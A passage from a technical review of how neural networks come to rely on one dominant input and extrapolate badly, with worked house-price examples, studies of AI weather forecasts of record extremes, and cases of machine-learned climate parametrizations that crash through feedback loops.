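where π is the cluster's share of the data, r is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose two clusters hold 95% and 5% of the cases, and r is 1 for both. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.83. With a variance of 0.5, they are 0.66 and 0.09, so the linear model hardly responds to the direction that identifies the small cluster. Hermann and colleagues assumed very small variances, which removes this effect. The formula describes the best linear fit to the data, so longer training would not change it.

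Lim and colleagues also show that penalising large outputs does not fully solve the problem. As the penalty grows, the boundary between the classes approaches the one a squared loss would produce, which still favours the large clusters. Starvation under cross-entropy is therefore only one cause of dominance.

Their proofs cover only linear networks, but they found similar patterns in a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of birds and of faces. Labels based on the shortcut matched the kernel's leading eigenfunctions better than the true labels did. However, a large eigenvalue does not guarantee a large influence on the trained network. Lim and colleagues point out that moving a cluster's centre further from zero raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight.

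### What the proofs of exclusive reliance assume

A bias towards one input is weaker than exclusive reliance on it. Several papers prove something close to exclusive reliance, but under narrow conditions.

Shah and colleagues analysed data in which one input separates the classes with a single cut, another needs two cuts, and many others are pure noise. They prove that gradient descent puts almost all the weight on the first input, while the weight on the second barely moves from its starting value. The proof applies to a network with one hidden layer in which training changes only the weights into that layer. It covers only a fixed, small number of training steps, so it doesn't show what longer training would do.

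In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues remove the limit on training time. They prove that, if training converges, an infinitely wide network ends up depending on a single input, however many complex inputs could also classify the data. The proof requires that exactly one input separates the classes with a single cut, and that the gap between the classes on that input is wide. House prices would not meet the first condition, because area and rooms both have a straight-line relation to price. On real photographs, the team found a weaker effect than dependence on one input: networks depended on a small part of the information in the input.

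Both theorems assume that the simple input always indicates the correct class. Counter-examples, where it indicates the wrong one, change the calculation. Suppose the first input of a logistic model matches the class in 99% of cases and the second always does. The model at first learns mostly from the first input. Once it gives 99% probability to the class that input indicates, each ordinary case has a q of 0.01 and each counter-example a q of 0.99. The ordinary cases then pull on the first weight with a strength of 0.99 × 0.01, and the counter-examples pull equally hard in the opposite direction, so this weight stops growing. Both kinds of case pull the second weight in the same direction, so it keeps growing, at about 4% of its original speed.

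*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses this competition in a two-layer ReLU network. Every input is +1 or −1, and the class depends on whether the first two inputs differ, as in the earlier two-coin example. This rule is called exclusive or (XOR). A third input matches the class except in a small share of counter-examples, and the rest are noise. The network is trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of cases.

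The weights on the shortcut grow exponentially from the start. The weights on the XOR rule also grow, but they get a much smaller initial push. Once the shortcut classifies most cases confidently, the gradient shrinks and the network almost stops learning the XOR rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that as the number of inputs increases, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary cases and 0% on counter-examples. This happens even when the network has enough data that it would learn the XOR rule if the shortcut were absent.

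However, the proof requires the share of counter-examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough fixed share of counter-examples, the network eventually learned the XOR rule and classified both groups correctly, but it also kept the shortcut in a separate set of units. The delay can be calculated from the paper's formula for an idealised network with one unit. If the weight on the XOR rule starts at 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut after about 13 units of training time with 10% counter-examples, 59 with 1%, and 404 with 0.1%.

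Gradient descent does not always make a network rely on a single input. A shortcut that works for every training example may stay dominant indefinitely, but one that fails on some examples can lose its dominance if training continues long enough. If training stops early, the network may be much the same in both cases.

### The amount of data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will move from a simple input to a complex one. They treat learning as data compression. To send someone the labels of N examples, a sender could first describe a model and then correct its errors. The total length of the message, in bits, is

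length of the model + N × average cost per label

The theory predicts that a network will use whichever input gives the shortest combined description of the model and the training labels. With few training examples, a simple model gives the shortest total because the model itself takes few bits to describe. A more complex and accurate model takes more bits to describe but saves a little on every label, so it gives a shorter total once there are enough examples.

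For instance, if a shortcut is right in 95% of cases and its errors are scattered at random, correcting them takes 0.286 bits per label. Suppose a perfect rule needs no corrections but takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. The switch to the perfect rule then comes at about 7,000 examples. It comes at about 25,000 if the shortcut is right in 99% of cases, and never if the shortcut is always right. Without a shortcut, the alternative would be guessing between two equally common classes, which takes one bit per label to correct, and the switch would come at about 2,000 examples. This fits the findings of Shah and colleagues and of LaBonte and Muthukumar, whose networks failed to learn a complex rule from data that would have been sufficient without the shortcut.

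To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones. The colour of a digit was an easy but unreliable clue, and its shape was harder to learn but reliable. With more data, the networks switched from colour to shape. Across clues of varying difficulty and reliability, the predicted switch points had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed ones. However, the theory predicts a sudden switch, and the networks changed gradually. The team also estimated the length of each model from how many examples a network needs to learn it, so the claim that networks learn short models first is partly built into the theory. The close match in switch points is stronger evidence for the theory.

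More data did not always make the networks more reliable. In another version, each picture carried one of many watermarks that helped predict the label only in the settings the training data came from. The networks first relied on the digit's shape, but with enough examples they learned the watermarks and relied on those instead. The theory assumes that competing models use entirely separate inputs, but Marty and colleagues expect networks to blend inputs in real tasks where several are partly predictive.

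A medical example suggests that a simple input can remain dominant even when relying on it causes many errors. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) compares networks trained to detect prostate tumours in ordinary colour images of stained tissue with networks trained on infrared images of the same tissue, which have ten channels that reflect its chemistry. On new patients, the infrared networks reached 76.4% accuracy, against 83.9% for the stained images. Missing information does not explain the gap, because a classifier reached 83.2% when trained on artificial stained images that another network had generated from the infrared ones.

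The researchers then reduced each image to its average colour or spectrum, which removed all spatial detail, and trained the networks again. Accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points on the stained images but by less than half a point on the infrared images. The original infrared networks had therefore gained almost nothing from the tissue's shapes and textures. Their dominant input was the average spectrum, a group of ten numbers.

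The spectrum alone could classify 82.6% of the training images correctly. Oh and colleagues propose that this left few errors from which a network could learn about shapes. The average colour of stained tissue is much less informative, so networks trained on stained images had to learn more than colour. To check this explanation, the team trained separate networks on single infrared bands. The more informative a band's average value was, the less its network responded to fine spatial detail.

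## How a dominant input produces an extreme output

Dependence on one input does not produce an absurd answer by itself. Model A's prediction of 3,228 for a home worth 300 also required a faulty entry, and a formula that multiplies any area by 3, however large. Four premises together lead to an extreme output of this kind:

- The output follows one input steeply, even at the unusual values the input now takes.
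- That input leaves its training range, or parts from the inputs it used to accompany.
- Nothing caps the output.
- No other input pulls the output back.

All four hold when model A receives an area in square feet. Relaxing them one at a time shows how much each contributes.

### Testing the premises in the town

A model can depend on area completely without following it steeply beyond the training range. Consider a network that predicts

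3 × area − 3 × ReLU(area − 200)

It gives the same predictions as A for every home in town, but above 200 square metres the second term cancels the slope, so the prediction stays at 600. For the entry of 1,076, it therefore predicts twice the true price, while A predicts 10.8 times the true price. Clipping A's predictions to the range of past prices would also give 600.

If the faulty area entry stays within the training range of 50 to 200, A's predictions stay between 150 and 600. A clerk who types 200 for a home of 50 square metres gets a prediction of four times the true price, which is a serious error but still a possible price.

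Other models can fail badly even when each input is inside the range. The model 6 × area − 75 × rooms, which also fits the town perfectly, predicts a price of −300 for a home of 50 square metres with eight rooms. Both values are ordinary, but the combination is new. The logistic model that gave the wrong class a probability of 98% also failed on an ordinary value of its stronger input.

Model B takes half of its normal prediction from the room count, which is still correct, so the faulty entry makes it predict 5.9 times the true price, compared with 10.8 times for Model A. Spreading the prediction across more inputs reduces the error further. If a model averaged k estimates of the price, each from a different input, this one bad entry would multiply the prediction by 1 + 9.76/k. With ten inputs, the prediction is still about twice the true price, and 98 inputs are needed to bring it within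 10%. An entry ten times as large would undo most of that improvement.

In B, the room count dilutes the error but doesn't pull the prediction back, because the model only adds its inputs together. To correct the error, a model has to compare them. For example, it could take the lower of 3 × area and 75 × rooms, which a ReLU network can calculate as

75 × rooms − ReLU(75 × rooms − 3 × area)

This model still predicts the correct price of 300 when someone enters the area in square feet or types 40 rooms instead of 4. But if someone types an area of 10 instead of 100, it predicts a price of 30. It fits the training homes exactly as well as A and B do, so the training loss is no reason to prefer it.

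### Why ReLU networks continue in a straight line

Model A is a straight line by construction, and large ReLU networks also become straight lines far from their data. Along any straight path through the input space, such a network has finitely many bends, and its slope is constant after the last one. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) explains that training places bends where the data curve, and that there are no examples outside the data to produce more.

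Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a more precise result. Let v be a direction from the origin and tv a point far out in that direction. Moving a further distance h then changes the output by an amount that approaches a fixed multiple of h:

f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → β × h as t → ∞

The slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The gap between the network's slope and β shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, so going ten times as far out cuts the bound on the gap to a tenth. The proof covers very wide two-layer networks trained with a squared loss. In experiments with other depths and widths, predictions became almost linear immediately outside the training range, where straight lines accounted for more than 99% of their variation.

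However, the data may not determine the slope. Suppose a network contains the term c × ReLU(area − 200). The term is zero for every home in the town, so training leaves c at its random starting value. If c is 1, the prediction for an area of 1,076 rises from 3,228 to 4,104, and if c is −3, it falls to 600. Aguilar and colleagues state more generally that, for any bounded training range, infinitely many processes agree arbitrarily closely inside the range but differ by arbitrary amounts outside it.

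Straight-line extrapolation is correct when the true relation is a straight line and the data determine its slope. Xu and colleagues proved that a very wide two-layer ReLU network learns such a relation everywhere, given enough data that extend in every direction from the origin. In their tests, errors were much larger when one input never varied or when some inputs took only negative values. The town's homes fail this condition too, because area and room count always rise together. No two homes differ in area but have the same room count, yet the clerk's error changes only the area. Xu and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations do harm for a similar reason, as when a collection of photographs shows camels only in deserts.

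A's prediction of 3,228 would be correct for a real house of 1,076 square metres if its price still followed area. A network that uses only area can't distinguish that house from a small home whose area was entered incorrectly, so it gives both the same prediction, which is far too high for the small home.

### The quadratic example

Rocha and colleagues trained small networks on the function x² for x between −3 and 3 to compare how different units behave outside the training range. At x = 3, the function equals 9 and has a slope of 6. A ReLU network that continues along this slope predicts about 6x − 9. This gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 1,191 instead of 40,000 at x = 200.

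Sigmoid units behave differently because their outputs level off in both directions. The sigmoid network flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Both values are well above the 9 at the edge of the data because they depend on the sum of the units' final contributions, not on the last training example. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that networks of sigmoid units, or the similar tanh units, always approach a constant, and that the gap to that constant shrinks exponentially with distance.

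A single GELU unit grows on one side and approaches zero on the other, so a network of such units might seem likely to do the same. It usually grows on both sides. To fit a curve that rises in both directions, the network needs some units that grow to the right and others that grow to the left. Two opposite units add up to

x × erf(x/√2)

where erf is the error function, which approaches 1 on the right and −1 on the left. The sum therefore grows like the distance from zero. In the trained network, 34 of the 64 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones, which produced slopes of +5.50 far to the right and −5.93 far to the left. The network's output was about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200. Of 15 networks of various widths, 14 grew on both sides. The exception had only positive input weights and levelled off on the left.

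The outputs of the ReLU and GELU networks grow without limit, but they can still be too low. At x = 200, both networks predict only about 3% of the true value, because the true curve steepens while their predictions continue in a straight line. If the true curve flattens instead, the straight line overshoots. Suppose a network learns the square root of x from examples up to x = 100, where the curve has a height of 10 and a slope of 0.05. Continuing in a straight line from there gives 505 at x = 10,000, but the true square root is 100. A faulty entry has the same effect as a curve that flattens completely, because the recorded area rises while the true price stays the same.

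Training several networks and comparing their answers gives only limited warning that a prediction is wrong. Pastore and Carnini (2020), in *Extrapolating from neural network models*, trained 100 small ReLU networks on different samples of x² between 0 and 1, and drew error bars that contained 68% of the predictions. Beyond x = 1 the bars widened quickly, but they included the true curve only up to about x = 1.25. The networks differed in slope, but all of them continued in straight lines, so their disagreement did not show that a straight line was the wrong shape. Giving a network x² as an additional input greatly improved its predictions between 1 and 2, because the true relation was then a straight line in one of its inputs. This remedy requires someone to know or guess the right formula.

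### Why a classifier can become more certain

A classifier that extrapolates in a straight line can become almost certain of a class for cases far from anything in its training data. It does not produce an absurd number, because softmax turns its scores into probabilities. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU classifiers normally behave this way.

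Take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. Once the network has passed its last bend, each class score is a straight line in α, and so is the difference between two scores. With two classes, the probability of the favoured one is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sα + c)))

where s is the slope of the difference and c is a constant. If s is positive, p approaches 1 as α grows. Hein and colleagues proved that for almost any starting input and any number of classes, some class reaches a probability as close to 1 as anyone likes. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in the network's outer pieces, which the researchers consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. The argument also works when only one input grows, provided that the scores respond to it differently.

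For example, suppose a classifier labels homes as expensive using the score difference 0.04 × area − 6. A home of 200 square metres, the largest in town, has a score difference of 2, which gives an 88% probability of being expensive. An area of 1,076 gives a difference of 37, and the probability of the other class falls below one in ten quadrillion. Softmax caps the output at 1, so an extreme output for a classifier is a probability very close to 1.

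A common way to reduce overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a fixed number, called the temperature. With a temperature of 10, the probability falls to 98% for the faulty entry, but it also falls to 55% for the home of 200 square metres. A larger faulty entry would bring its probability back to nearly 100%. Hein and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling can't detect such cases.

Near-certainty far from the data is avoidable. Radial basis function (RBF) networks score a case by its closeness to training examples, so every score falls to nearly zero when the case is far from all of them, and each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU network but adds a class that provably outweighs the original ones far from the data.

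The theorem by Hein and colleagues also assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed minimum and maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. It is more relevant to measured quantities such as areas, incomes or doses, where a change of unit or a missing decimal point can make a value many times larger.

### Drift towards an average answer

Networks with many inputs often behave differently on unfamiliar data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text networks on eight data sets, using three loss functions. They then tested the networks on data that differed increasingly from the training data. As the differences grew, the predictions tended towards a constant, usually close to the best answer a model could give if it ignored its inputs. With a squared loss, that answer is the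 average outcome, which would be 375 in the town. With cross-entropy, it is the share of each class in the training data.

The team examined smaller networks to find out why. The weights in the later layers responded mainly to a few patterns common in the training images. Rotated or noisy images matched these patterns less well, so the signal weakened from layer to layer. The biases, which do not depend on the input, then made up most of the output. The researchers calculated the output that the biases would produce if there were no signal at one of the last layers, and it closely matched the constant.

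This finding is compatible with the theorem by Hein and colleagues, which concerns a different kind of unfamiliar input. Rotating an image changes its pattern but leaves the pixel values at their normal size, whereas the theorem covers inputs that keep their pattern while their values get larger. Kang and colleagues also proved a result about shrinking signals, but only for simplified ReLU networks with inputs of limited size. In such a network without biases, multiplying the input by ten also multiplies the output by ten, so the signal would grow if the input size were not limited.

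Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about diverging predictions to networks that output an unrestricted number and have no normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network to a standard size. The table summarises the evidence for different conditions.

| Network | Change in the input | Usual output far from the data |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or GELU, predicts a number, few inputs, no normalisation | One value becomes very large | Straight line without limit |
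| Sigmoid or tanh, predicts a number | One value becomes very large | A constant, not necessarily the average |
| ReLU classifier with softmax | Values become very large | Near-certainty about one class |
| Deep image or text network | Unfamiliar patterns at normal size | Often close to the average answer |

Kang and colleagues' explanation also suggests how a shortcut would affect an image network. If a familiar background disappears, the signal may weaken and the output may move towards the average. But if an unfamiliar object appears against that background, the signal could stay strong and the network could be confidently wrong. The researchers found exceptions to this drift towards the average, including adversarial inputs, and acknowledge that they can't yet specify when it will occur or how far it will go.

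Rocha and colleagues argue that a plausible constant can be more dangerous than a diverging prediction because it arouses less suspicion. If a model in the town predicted 375 for a home worth 150, the prediction would be two and a half times the home's value but well within the range of local prices. Almost anyone who read a valuation of 3,228 would question it. In an automatic system without checks, however, no one would catch either error, and the extreme prediction would do more damage, especially if it became the input to the next prediction.

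For classifiers, the constant is sometimes easy to recognise. If ten classes are equally common, predictions that drift towards 10% for each are visibly uncertain. But if 99% of the patients in the training data were healthy, the same drift leads to a 99% probability of health, which looks like a confident diagnosis.

Kang and colleagues showed that the choice of training task can make the constant more useful. They trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, choosing a label without looking at the image earns −3.5 on average, so predictions that drift towards the average rewards favour abstaining. These networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while ordinary classifiers given the same option almost never abstained.

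### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasts provide a large real-world test of what happens when a variable leaves its training range. AI weather models are neural networks that learn to predict the weather from decades of past data, usually a reconstruction called ERA5. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) compares three of them, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

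Zhang and colleagues counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it went beyond every value for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, counting each grid point and time separately. HRES predicted the records more accurately at almost all forecast lengths, although most of the AI models were better on ordinary days. The AI models usually predicted temperatures that were too low for the heat records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature exceeded the previous record. They compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme training value for each location. This failure is the opposite of model A's, because the predictions change too little when conditions become extreme.

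Two evaluations from October 2026 dispute this interpretation. Both point out that the AI models in the April study were trained to minimise squared error, so each forecast estimates the average of the possible outcomes. Even a perfect estimate of that average is too low on days when a heat record is broken. Suppose the possible temperatures for tomorrow follow a normal distribution with a mean of 38 degrees and a standard deviation of 2. On days that turn out hotter than 40 degrees, the correct average forecast of 38 is too low by 3.1 degrees on average. On days hotter than 42, it is too low by 4.7. The error grows as the chosen days become more extreme, even though the forecast is correct. HRES, by contrast, simulates one possible future, so it does not average out the extremes.

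Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by repeating the comparison on cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted a record, and HRES was still more accurate. However, in *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) found that the models' rankings on temperature could reverse when they measured the errors against a different reconstruction of the same weather, even for heat records that both kinds of model had predicted. HRES had a more consistent advantage in predicting the strength of observed wind records. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical adjustment to all the forecasts before comparing them, and found that the AI models had more potential to predict extremes in most cases.

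Probabilistic models avoid much of the problem because they produce many possible forecasts instead of one average. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues compared two such AI systems, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's set of 50 physics-based forecasts for 2022. At three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 reduced the error in the predicted probability of a heat record by 24%, and WeatherGen reduced it by 21%. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, while 9–17% were hotter than all the WeatherNext 2 forecasts and 11–21% were hotter than all the WeatherGen forecasts. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9–16%, so many of those misses occurred because the forecasts were too similar to one another. Even with the correction,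 the physics-based system had worse probability scores than the AI systems.

The size of the advantage depended on which data were treated as the true temperature. The two AI systems were sometimes less accurate than the physics-based one when judged against ERA5, but they were more accurate again when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. On the station measurements, WeatherNext 2 reduced the error for record temperatures by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours.

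Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four probabilistic AI systems with a physics-based one and found that the AI systems' advantage for heat generally grew as the threshold moved further beyond the local record. Two days ahead, their combined error in the probability and severity of records was 18–34% lower than the physics-based system's at the old record. It was 55–62% lower at a threshold two standard deviations higher (based on how much the local monthly maximum varies between years). But only 28 cases passed that higher threshold, and some may belong to the same heatwave. Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, since the physics-based system predicted such extreme heat about eight times too often. In the 28 cases that did pass the threshold, three of the four AI systems had larger errors than the physics-based one. The results for cold were more convincing because the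 AI systems also better predicted the records that occurred, while the results for wind were mixed.

Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble predicting records because these models learn from the same historical data. The October results are evidence against a general failure beyond local records, at least for temperature. As Wessel and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't rule out a limit on extrapolation, because a forecast can be better than the physics-based one and still be poor.

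A global model also learns from all regions, so a temperature that has never occurred in London in July may still be common in its training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that GraphCast and another AI model forecast the 2024 rainfall in Dubai up to eight days ahead, although the amount was about twice the highest value for the region in the training data. The proposed explanation is that similar weather systems had occurred in other regions. A forecast also uses pressure, wind and temperature over a wide area, so one unprecedented local value doesn't necessarily determine it. In the town, by contrast, model A used only a home's area, and it had never received a value near 1,076 from any home.

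Removing similar events from the whole training set is therefore a stricter test. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI weather model trained without the strongest tropical cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms, the most intense kind. Zhang and colleagues report that one such model, FourCastNet, made substantially better forecasts when its training data included these storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three newer probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones and found substantial progress in predicting the storms' paths but continuing errors in predicting their intensity.

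## When predictions feed back into the dominant input

In an atmospheric simulation or a self-driving car, each output of the network helps determine its next input. The same error can then pass through the network thousands of times, and a dependence on one input that would be tolerable in a single prediction can make errors grow out of control. The home valuations in the town don't have this feedback, because a wrong valuation does not change a home's floor area, and the next valuation starts from the same record.

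### When errors grow and when they die out

Suppose a model values homes mainly from last month's average sale price, and sellers partly follow its valuations. Let xₜ be how far the average price in month t lies above its proper level, and yₜ the resulting error in the valuations:

yₜ = s × xₜ

xₜ₊₁ = a × xₜ + b × yₜ

Here s is the model's sensitivity to the average price, a is the part of the deviation that lasts into the next month anyway, and b is the part of the valuation error that sellers pass on. Together the two lines give xₜ₊₁ = r × xₜ, with r = a + bs. A deviation shrinks toward zero if r is between −1 and 1, and grows if r is outside that range.

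If a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, a model with a sensitivity of 1 has an r of 0.9, and one with a sensitivity of 1.5 has an r of 1.1. If the average price starts 10 thousand too high, the first month's valuations are 10 thousand too high with the first model and 15 thousand too high with the second. After five years, the deviation in the average price has almost vanished with the first model but has grown to 3,045 thousand with the second, about eight times the price of an average home.

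Small errors can also build up when r is below 1. If the model's own errors add a further d to the average price every month, the deviation settles at d / (1 − r), which is ten times d when r is 0.9.

An ordinary held-out test, which climate researchers call an offline test, takes every input from stored records, so it measures the error of a single step. But r also depends on a and b, which describe the model's surroundings. To find r, researchers have to run the model inside its loop (online) or analyse the loop mathematically.

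### A climate simulation that crashed after six days

Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes typically 25 to 200 km wide. Thunderstorms are much smaller, so modellers add a formula, called a parametrization, that estimates their combined effect on each box. In *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019) replaced this formula with a neural network.

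The network predicted how fast small-scale processes such as cloud formation, rain and radiation heat and moisten the air at every height in a column 160 km wide. Its inputs were the temperature and humidity at each height in that column, the sea surface temperature and the incoming sunlight. The training data came from a detailed simulation of an ocean-covered planet on a 4 km grid. Brenowitz and Bretherton took 80 days of output, saved every three hours, and averaged it over 160 km squares, which gave about 5.2 million examples. The network learned to predict the changes in heat and moisture that the large-scale winds did not explain.

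The two researchers knew that such networks could be unstable, so they penalized single-column simulations in the loss when they drifted from normal conditions. The penalty worked for single columns, where the effect of the winds was fixed in advance. In the full atmospheric model, the network's heating changed the winds, and the winds changed the network's next inputs. This loop ran every two simulated minutes, or 720 times per simulated day. Intense storms the size of a single grid box appeared in the tropics, and the simulation crashed after six days.

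To find the cause, Brenowitz and Bretherton calculated the derivative of every output with respect to every input for an average column at the equator. They compared this matrix, the linearised response function, with one another researcher had obtained by disturbing a detailed cloud simulation. In the simulation, heating at a given height depended mainly on the air below, as expected, since storm clouds grow upwards. In the network, heating and moistening at all heights depended strongly on humidity near the tropopause, the upper boundary of the weather layer. For one extra gram of water per kilogram of air there, the network predicted drying of more than 10 grams per kilogram per day at all lower levels.

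Air that cold normally holds far less than a gram of water vapour per kilogram, so this figure is a slope, not the effect of a typical change. The paper did not calculate what share of the output's variance came from this humidity. But when predictions feed back into the input, a steep slope can be enough to make them unreliable or extreme.

Humidity near the tropopause is a result of rainstorms, which lift water to that height. The water lasts there only about three hours, so moist air is a sign that a storm is under way or has just passed. The training snapshots were also three hours apart, and rain appeared in the same snapshot as the moisture lifted with it. Humidity near the tropopause therefore predicted rain very well in stored data, although moistening the air there would not cause rain below.

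The reversed relation created a feedback loop inside the atmospheric model. A little extra moisture near the tropopause made the network predict more rain and more heating. The heated air rose faster and carried more moisture upwards, which raised the same input again. Brenowitz and Bretherton note that some hand-designed parametrizations had caused similar storms, which critics had also blamed on a confusion of cause and effect.

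Adding layers or weights to the network did not prevent the crash. Brenowitz and Bretherton then trained it without humidity above the level of about 450 millibars and temperature above the level of about 225 millibars. Drying responded to the remaining inputs about a tenth as strongly as before, and simulations ran for up to 100 days without crashing. They call removing these inputs a rather crude human intervention and hope that later methods will find such inputs automatically.

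### Errors that remained without a crash

In the stabilised simulation, net tropical rainfall (rain minus evaporation) was 40% too low after about ten days, although the average moisture was nearly right. The large circulation that carries air between the equator and the subtropics lost half its strength.

Brenowitz and Bretherton link these errors to another excessive dependence, on the total moisture in a column. In the detailed simulation, columns with the same total moisture could have very different amounts of rain. The network predicted similar amounts for them, so it produced light rain across most of the tropics instead of heavy rain in some places and none in others. Brenowitz and Bretherton suggest that this widespread light rain gradually evened out the moisture.

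Rainfall rises roughly exponentially with moisture, so reducing the moisture contrast between columns reduces total rainfall even when the average moisture stays the same. Suppose rainfall is eʷ, where w is moisture on a suitable scale, and w is 1 in half the columns and −1 in the other half. The average rainfall is 1.54. If the values change to 0.5 and −0.5, the average falls to 1.13, a drop of 27%.

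Errors in the temperature and humidity forecasts were still about half those of the same atmospheric model without any parametrization of small-scale processes. That model was a weak baseline, though, since it too crashed, after nine days.

### Predicting instability before the simulation starts

A full simulation is an expensive way to discover that a network is unstable. Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, developed a cheaper test. They combined the network's derivatives with simplified equations for gravity waves, in which air moves up and down as the disturbance travels sideways. For each wavelength, the result has the form

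dv/dt = T × v

where v lists the disturbances in humidity, heat and vertical wind at every height. The matrix T contains both the network's derivatives and the physics of the waves, so it does for many variables what r does for one. Each eigenvalue of T describes one possible wave. The real part gives the rate at which it grows or decays, and the imaginary part gives its speed.

One wave in the original network's analysis was 6,283 km long and grew at a rate of 1.29 per day. It grew by only 0.18% per two-minute step, which almost no one-step test would detect, but over six days this growth makes the wave about 2,300 times as large.

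The team then calculated what would happen without the upper-level inputs. The table gives the speed of the fastest growing wave in each case.

| Upper-level humidity | Upper-level temperature | Fastest growing wave | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included | Included | 50 m/s | Crashed |
| Included | Removed | 50 m/s | Not run |
| Removed | Included | 100 m/s | Not run |
| Removed | Removed | 1 m/s | Stable |

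In this analysis, removing only the humidity, the input with the suspicious derivatives, did not solve the problem. The upper-level temperature also reflects the storms below, and the growing waves disappeared or slowed down only when both inputs were removed. The team removed inputs by setting the relevant derivatives to zero, so a network retrained without one of the inputs might behave differently.

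Even the stable network had some growing waves that barely moved. Crashes occurred only with growing waves faster than 5 metres per second. Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues suspect that these faster waves push the inputs to the edge of the training range, where the network extrapolates and causes the final, rapid blow-up.

### Networks that crashed for another reason

The same paper examined two networks trained on a different climate model, which contains a small cloud simulation in every column. One network had run stably for several simulated years. The other, trained on a version with larger cloud simulations and tuned less carefully, always crashed within 2 to 15 days. Its problems began in the middle latitudes, not the tropics.

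With the upper half of the temperature and humidity inputs removed, the simulation still crashed after about three days, so the confusion between rain and its effects does not explain this failure. The wave analysis did detect the failure, showing many waves that grew at about 1 per day and travelled at 5 to 20 metres per second.

This network reacted erratically to small changes in its inputs. The team made 128 copies of each input, altered every copy at random and averaged the network's outputs, which smoothed out the steepest responses. With random changes of 15% or less, every simulation crashed within 21 days. At 20%, simulations could run much longer. In the wave analysis, the improvement had appeared at about 16%. Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues do not recommend the method as a general cure, because large random changes also take inputs outside the training range. The experiment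 suggests that excessive sensitivity can destabilise a loop whether or not the network treats an effect as a cause.

### Why random forests do not blow up

A random forest is a different kind of model, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts a case by a series of cut-offs and returns the average outcome of the training cases in the same group. *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection* (2018) points out that every prediction is therefore an average of training outcomes, which may make a climate simulation more stable. *Coupled online learning as a way to tackle instabilities and biases* (2019) compares a forest to a lookup table, which cannot return the unphysical values that lead to a blow-up.

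In the town, a forest would never value a home at more than 600 thousand, the highest price in its training data. If the average price should be 375 thousand, the forest can overvalue the average home by at most 225 thousand. With this limit, the average price in the earlier loop with r = 1.1 stops rising at 0.4 × 225 / 0.5 = 180 thousand above 375 thousand, which is still far too high.

*Machine Learning Climate Model Dynamics* (Brenowitz, Henn and colleagues, 2020) compared a random forest and a ReLU network trained on the same data from a global simulation with real continents and mountains. The network had a higher offline R², the share of the output's variance that a model explains, at every height. In the full atmospheric model, the network's simulation crashed after about seven days, while the forest's completed the ten-day run.

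Until it crashed, the network's simulation gave the best forecasts of the height of the 500-millibar pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather. The forest's limited outputs prevented its simulation from crashing, but the simulated atmosphere gradually became too dry.

*Use of neural networks for stable, accurate and physically consistent parameterization* (2020) describes a neural network that ran stably and was more accurate offline than a comparable random forest. The network's structure makes its predictions physically consistent, whereas a random forest's predictions are consistent automatically because they average outcomes that already obey the laws of physics.

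### From days to decades

Later networks have run for much longer, usually with added physical rules. Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model*, tested several designs in a model with real geography. All the simple feedforward networks crashed within three months. U-Nets, a more elaborate design, completed a year, but without physical rules their global temperature error could exceed 10 degrees.

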